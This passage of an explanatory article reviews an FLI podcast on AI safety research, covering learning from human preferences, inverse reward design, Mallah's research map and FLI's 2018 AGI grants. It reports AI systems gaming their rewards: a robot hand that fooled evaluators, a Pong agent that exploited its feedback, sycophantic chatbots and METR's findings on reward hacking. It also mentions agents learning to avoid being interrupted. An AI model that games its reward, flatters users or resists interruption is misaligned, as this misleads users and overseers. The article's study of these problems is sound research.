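With totals of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Totals of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. The predictor's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71.

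Their best-known demonstration is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, while the robot gained about 70 hours of simulated experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip and got a less elegant flip. The researchers made the backflip comparisons themselves, so this result does not show that outsiders could teach the robot as well.

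Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm did most of the comparing in the other experiments. Training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training with the true reward on eight standard robot simulations. Atari games were harder, and even with 5,500 comparisons the system could not get past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. Mallah's claim that the method made learning from preferences possible on a new scale was fair, since Christiano and colleagues estimated that a separate reward predictor cut the amount of human feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000.

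### Finn's "guarantee" and the later record

Finn said that with this method "you can basically guarantee" behaviour you are happy with, if the system successfully optimises for your preferences. This is true almost by definition if "preferences" means everything you really want, but in practice the system optimises a prediction of what a rater will choose. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes this proxy reward from the ground-truth reward, which is usually too difficult to specify. Finn's guarantee holds only if raising the proxy reward also raises the ground-truth reward.

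Evidence from 2017 already suggested that it might not. OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, which tricked the evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge. They also warned that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

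In one Pong test, Christiano and colleagues calculated the comparisons from the game's true score, so every comparison was correct, but they collected them only at the beginning of training. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and played endless rallies. They addressed this by continuing to ask for comparisons as the system's behaviour changed, and Finn also said that people give feedback "throughout the process of learning". More feedback would not have revealed the robot hand's failure, however, because the evaluators would have kept approving of what it did.

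Preference training has since become a standard part of building language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two written answers instead of two clips. By 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were using it for their chatbots.

One of its best-documented problems is sycophancy, in which a model flatters users by agreeing with them when it should correct them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had become excessively flattering. Raters' choices are a plausible cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of comparisons collected by Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

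Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can make such a bias worse. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's learned reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief half the time, and endorsing it earns one more point than correcting it. After training with β = 1, the model endorses the belief 73% of the time, and with β = 2, 88%. A model that starts at 1% rises only to 2.7% with β = 1, so a model that already corrects the belief almost every time changes little. In experiments, they found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this predicted which way a model's behaviour would shift. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward.

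*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares open models at successive stages of training and concludes that sycophancy comes mainly from the earlier stages, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers, with preference training playing a secondary role. But those models were trained with methods such as direct preference optimisation, which uses preference comparisons without a separate reward predictor, so the result is weaker evidence about the method Finn was discussing. Neither this finding nor the previous one supports a guarantee, and the two are compatible, since preference training can amplify a habit that began earlier.

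Reward hacking, in which a system earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how people or programs measure success, has also continued. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR published a report titled *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*. The problem can come from human raters, but also from the automatic checks, such as software tests, that developers use in training. Shapira and colleagues point out that when such a check rewards bad answers, the mistake is in the specification. Learning from preferences was supposed to avoid this old difficulty of writing a good reward function.

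### Inverse reward design

The second safety paper, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), keeps the handwritten reward function but changes how a robot interprets it. The robot treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. Both guests had some connection to the work, since FLI helped fund it and the researchers were at Finn's university.

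In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function does not penalise it. A robot that follows the function literally may drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

The alternative is for the robot to consider many possible true reward functions. Each has a list of weights w, one for each type of terrain. The robot works out how likely each list is, given Alice's stated reward w̃:

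P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is how likely the list was beforehand, and φ̃ counts the squares of each terrain that the robot crosses in training when it follows Alice's reward. The number β is higher when the robot assumes Alice is more competent, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other rewards she might have written would have done.

Suppose the training route covers eight squares of dirt, one of grass and the target, and the weights are 0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass and 1 for the target. Then w·φ̃ is 0.8 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.6. The route contains no lava, so the total is the same whether the weight for lava is −10 or +10. The robot can therefore tell that Alice's reward doesn't show how good or bad lava is. It samples likely weights and plans for the worst of them, so here it treats lava as −10 and goes around it.

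Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot could identify each terrain directly, it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, it had only 50 sensor readings for each square and no signal for lava. It still avoided lava when the reward was calculated from the raw readings, but did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as one of the three familiar terrains. The labels are not a linear function of the readings, so it was harder for the robot to find a linear reward that explained the training behaviour and to work out how uncertain that reward was.

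Mallah said that the system tries to understand what its designer intended. That description is generous, since the robot avoids lava only because it recognizes that it doesn't know what Alice thinks of it. The same caution would make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought that asking the designer further questions would be key to solving this problem. They also acknowledged that they had used small maps and simple rewards, and assumed that designers make random mistakes rather than systematic ones.

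Later researchers took up the idea of asking questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer compare possible reward functions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with cautious planning. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) applies the approach to simulated driving, with a simulated designer. Researchers still cite the original work, for example in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) and *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), which is about rewards written by language models. The work has mainly influenced research and has had far less commercial uptake than preference training.

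### Fairness

Fairness in machine learning was the last topic before Conn asked about hopes for 2018. Finn's main example was a self-driving car that learns to recognise pedestrians in mostly white communities and is then less accurate with people of colour. She expected similar problems in speech recognition and in decisions about health insurance when the training data do not represent the whole population. Data collected by people can also pass on their prejudices. Researchers had concluded that no single solution would fit every case.

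When Finn said that some remedies were controversial, Mallah asked for an example. She did not name one, but said that people had not even agreed on what "fair" means, which makes it hard to build a fair system. Mallah replied "I see" and did not give his own view.

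## What Mallah said safety research needed

In the December 2016 team review, Mallah said safety research needed more money, more work on value alignment and a way to see the whole field at once. In the review a year later, he announced grants for research that would "still be relevant" when AGI arrives. His long survey of the field and his work planning the grants show more of his reasoning.

### Acceptance and money

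Mallah's highlight of 2016 was the "continued mainstreaming" of safety research. He mentioned papers from DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI, and the growing number of professors, postdocs and graduate students working on it. White House reports that year also covered safety, mostly in the near term, but he said they did not dismiss concerns about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) later this century. He wanted more funding for safety work that could scale to such systems.

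His colleagues in the Future of Life Institute's 2016 review saw the same trend. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder, recalled that it used to be easy to find every paper and research group. The field had been so "funding-starved and talent-starved" that fairly small sums had made an enormous difference. They had different priorities for what should come next:

- Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder who had just joined DeepMind, wanted a portfolio of approaches. Many teams would start from different assumptions, in the hope that some of them turn out to be right.
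- Aguirre wanted better forecasts. Most people seemed to expect human-level AI in thirty or fifty years, he said, but if it were eight years away, "we should be freaking out right now".
- Meia Chita-Tegmark wanted social scientists to study how AI affects people, including those who lose their jobs, the elderly and anyone who wants privacy.

Mallah's survey shows that he also favoured a portfolio. Aguirre's point poses a problem for the later grants, because it is hard to pick research that will still matter when AGI arrives without some idea of when that will be and how the systems will work.

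By December 2017 Mallah thought that AI researchers had come to accept concerns about safety. After a recent talk to researchers and entrepreneurs in Boston, he said he was not "receiving push back anymore". That is weak evidence, since people who attend a talk on AI safety are not a random sample and may keep their objections to themselves. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said in its 2017 review that over a thousand AI researchers had signed the Asilomar Principles, 23 statements from a conference that January, which mention both superintelligence and existential risk. This evidence is broader, but signing takes little effort, and Tegmark also said that there was "virtually no funding" for safety research on superintelligence.

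Safety research has more money now. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $3 million in 2018, most of it on research, according to its annual report for that year, *Making a Difference*. In July 2026 it published a single grant of $1.95 million, described in its *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026). The nonprofit Foresight Institute awards $4.5–5.5 million a year for AI safety, according to its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025). FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a programme with $12 million from the funder Open Philanthropy. These sums cover different periods and purposes, so they do not add up to a total for the field. Besides limited money, FAR.AI had too few people to evaluate applications, so it could consider only researchers whom experts had nominated.

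### The research landscape

In the 2016 review, Mallah said that FLI was working on resources to help people visualise safety research, "because it's actually quite a lot". The main one was version 0.41 of *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (Mallah, 2017), which he last edited on 2 January 2017. *The Landscape* borrowed heavily from two research agendas from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the mathematics of safe AI; *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues; and FLI's earlier list of priorities. Fifteen people gave Mallah feedback, including Krakovna and Paul Christiano.

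There is also an interactive version, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Research Landscape*, in which readers can zoom in on a topic, see its definition and find out how it connects to others. The written version has five main divisions:

| Division | What it covers | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Open problems in logic, decision-making and ethics | 26 |
| Verification | Proving that a system meets its formal specification | 11 |
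| Validation | Making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway | 137 |
| Security | Resisting attacks, containing a system and preventing misuse | 19 |
| Control | Letting people oversee, correct and interrupt a system | 30 |

The table-setting robot that stacks all the plates at one end could pass verification because its software does what the specification requires, but it fails validation because the specification was wrong.

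The map's table of contents lists 223 topics, 169 of which have no subdivisions. The "200 different types of safety techniques" that Mallah mentioned to Goodfellow that month is therefore a fair round number for the map's size, but many of the topics are not techniques. Infinite ethics, for example, is the question of how to weigh the interests of individuals in a universe that may contain infinitely many of them. Mallah wrote that the vast majority of the techniques were still exploratory, so developers could not yet have used much of the list when he asked at what point they should have to use all 200.

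One branch of the map runs through five levels:

1. Validation.
2. Value alignment. Mallah warned that any single, pithy rule for machine ethics would probably have holes in it, so he wanted several methods.
3. Robust human imitation. People show a system in detail what they want, instead of writing it down.
4. Inverse reinforcement learning. The system starts with a person's behaviour and works out what reward function the person seems to be following.
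5. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the robot play a game in which both get the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function.

In the cooperative version, the person takes an action aᴴ and the robot takes an action aᴿ at each step t, in a situation s. Both then receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where θ stands for what the person values. The aim is to maximise the expected value of

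Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ),

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot does not know θ, so it can earn more by learning about it, and the person can earn more by teaching.

Suppose a robot is going to pick fruit for someone who likes apples and, with probability ½ as far as the robot knows, also likes pears. The apple tree is close by and the pear tree is at the far end of the garden. A person picking fruit only for themselves would go to the apple tree in either case, so the robot would learn nothing by watching. But if the person knows that the robot is learning, it makes sense for someone who likes pears to walk to the pear tree once. A robot that expects this can learn from one demonstration whether the person likes pears, since someone who stays at the apple tree probably doesn't. The walk takes time, but the robot then picks the right fruit for the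 rest of the season.

Mallah wrote that inverse reinforcement learning might not scale safely because it assumes that people are pursuing a specific reward function, when they are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". The cooperative version also does not determine which of the values it finds are fundamental and which are only means to an end. For example, someone who picks pears may love pears or may be selling them. If a robot wrongly assumes that a seller loves pears, it will keep picking them after the price collapses and the seller no longer wants them.

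### How people used the map

Mallah presented the landscape at Beneficial AI 2017, FLI's conference at Asilomar, California. He said in the 2017 review that participants used it as "sort of a touchpoint" and a way to coordinate. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists him on a panel about the technical research agenda with Amodei, Krakovna and three others, but it does not mention the landscape. His own remark is the main evidence that researchers there used it. Later that year, FLI's call for grant proposals referred applicants to the landscape for a general summary of the issues and definitions of key terms.

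Lucas Perry ended 2017 with a second map, now online as the *FLI Value Alignment Research Landscape*. It adds ethics and governance to the technical topics. Perry and Chita-Tegmark had just organised a workshop at which philosophers, social scientists, political scientists and AI researchers discussed whose values an AI should have. Perry hoped the maps would help experts from different fields learn each other's jargon.

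Mallah aimed for a comprehensive reference work, so his map showed newcomers how much there was to do but not where to begin. More recent lists are shorter. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* covers 21 areas and acknowledges a bias towards those its grant evaluators know. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, sorts research into three broad areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. It came out of a conference in Singapore that April, and SCAI's *Richard MALLAH* (2025) lists him as a participant. His 2017 map included a clear precursor to the control area but gave risk assessment a much smaller place.

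### Was value alignment neglected?

In December 2016 Mallah said that value alignment was "not something we see supported in mainstream AI research". He thought this was a serious gap because people would not be able to give advanced systems explicit instructions for everything. The systems would have to make decisions based on what they think is right, and researchers did not yet even know how to structure that kind of thinking.

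In the same episode, Krakovna praised three safety papers from that year:

- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which appeared at NIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences.
- Safely interruptible agents, from DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If people sometimes stop a robot before it collects its reward, the robot may learn to avoid being stopped. The paper sets out conditions under which a learning system has no such incentive.
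- Logical inductors, from MIRI, which describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

Only the first is directly about learning human values, but it shows that Mallah overstated his case, because a mainstream conference had accepted value alignment work from a well-known professor. His claim is more convincing if "supported" means funded. Conn noted that many of that year's safety papers had received at least some funding from FLI. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) also lists several grants for work on human values. Russell and Owain Evans were improving inverse reinforcement learning, Christiano was studying how to supervise increasingly powerful systems, and Francesca Rossi was working on how to specify ethical laws as constraints. This suggests that capable researchers were willing to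 do the work when somebody paid for it.

The neglect is over, at least in industry, where developers routinely train chatbots on human preferences. It is less clear how far such training carries over to new situations. In his 2017 survey, Mallah pointed out that a system would have to be "causally compelled" to follow the right ethics as well as know it. In experiments on older Claude models, reported in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. So learning to give good advice changed how the model itself acted, at least on that test. When they instead trained directly on cases like those in the test, the score improved but the results of separate audits did not, so a developer who looked only at the test score would have wrongly thought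 the problem was solved.

Mallah also asked how firmly a system should hold on to the values it starts with, a question that better training cannot answer. He imagined an AI built hundreds of years ago and never allowed to update its values. Its behaviour would seem very odd today. But if a system may revise its values, somebody has to decide how fast and in what direction, and he listed this as an open problem.

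### The 2018 grants

Mallah announced the new grants programme in the 2017 team review. The idea was to pay for research on present-day systems, or on models and theory, that would probably still matter when AGI arrived. The call, in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), turned this into a condition. Applicants had to address AGI directly or explain why their work was a necessary stepping stone towards safe AGI. The other terms were:

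- Grants of roughly $50,000 to $400,000, for up to three years.
- Ranking by expected benefit per dollar. Reviewers could back a project that would probably fail if success would be important enough.
- A preference for work that ordinary funders would not pay for. FLI warned that it would reject existing research programmes repackaged to fit the theme.
- About 70% of the money for computer science and related fields, and about 30% for economics, law, policy and other subjects.

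FLI reported that 181 teams applied for a total of $47 million. It could cover only 4% of that, and it funded ten projects with money from Elon Musk. Conn (2018) lists the winners in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*. The subjects below follow the abstracts in FLI's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*.

| Lead researcher | Subject | Amount recommended |
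|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Governing advanced AI | $276,000 |
| Marcus Hutter | A mathematical theory of controlling a general AI | $276,000 |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Learning the preferences of people who differ | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans | Splitting hard reasoning into small tasks | $225,000 |
| The Anh Han | Incentives to keep safety agreements in an AI race | $224,747 |
| Jose Hernandez-Orallo | Measuring generality and its risks | $220,000 |
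| Peter Stone | Teaching morality through human feedback | $200,000 |
| Josh Tenenbaum | How people cooperate with unfamiliar partners | $150,000 |
| Stefano Ermon | Learning rewards where several agents interact | $100,000 |
| James Miller | A guide to utility functions for AGI theorists | $78,289 |

The amounts add up to $2,000,036. FLI's archive lists the same figures for Hutter (*The Control Problem for Universal AI*), Hernandez-Orallo (*Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*) and Han (*Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race*). All the amounts are recommendations, because FLI advised a separate charitable fund, which made the grants. If Dafoe's, Han's and Miller's projects count as social science, they received 29% of the money, very close to the planned share.

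Evans's project, a test of Christiano's capability amplification, is the clearest example of what Mallah wanted. Capability amplification only works if hard reasoning can be broken into small, mostly independent pieces. In 2018 no AI was good enough to test this directly, so Evans planned to use people instead. To check a long argument, for example, one person might judge whether a quotation is accurate and another whether a single step follows, without either reading the whole argument. If people cannot reach good answers this way, better AI may not help, because the difficulty is in dividing up the reasoning.

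In 2019 Evans, William Saunders and Andreas Stuhlmüller published *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, which proposed experiments with machine learning systems but left open whether the most important kinds of reasoning can be split up.

Dafoe's programme had a more visible effect. He planned to study Chinese AI policy, relations between governments and AI firms, ways of verifying international agreements on AI, and the features of AI that would shape how states govern it. In 2021 the programme, by then at Oxford, became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. A grant of $276,000 can have paid for only a small part of that. His questions remain relevant, since governments and researchers are still working out how one country could check another's promises about AI.

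Of the technical projects, Sadigh's is closest to how developers train models now. She wanted to learn from people's comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but without assuming that everyone shares one reward function. A system that averages the preferences of two groups with opposite tastes can please neither. Hutter's project was much more speculative. He wanted to extend his theory of an ideal general learner to one that is part of the world it is learning about.

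### From values to risk management

Mallah's later work gives more attention to what people should do if alignment fails. CARMA, the organisation he founded, starts from the view that "no single solution will suffice" and layers technical, governance and security measures. It studies how people put new AI capabilities to good and bad uses. It also expects powerful general-purpose agents that are hard to align, and studies how to curtail or control them. Mallah had included control in his 2017 map, but on the podcast he talked about giving systems the right values.

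The change also brings him back to his earlier career in financial risk management. In 2025 he and three co-authors at CARMA published *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, which borrows a method from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace how each feature of an AI system, such as its capabilities or what it has access to, could lead to harm in society. They also estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. Nuclear engineers can base some of these estimates on decades of records about pumps and valves. Few such records exist for an AI system with new abilities, so assessors write down the evidence and assumptions behind each number for others to challenge.
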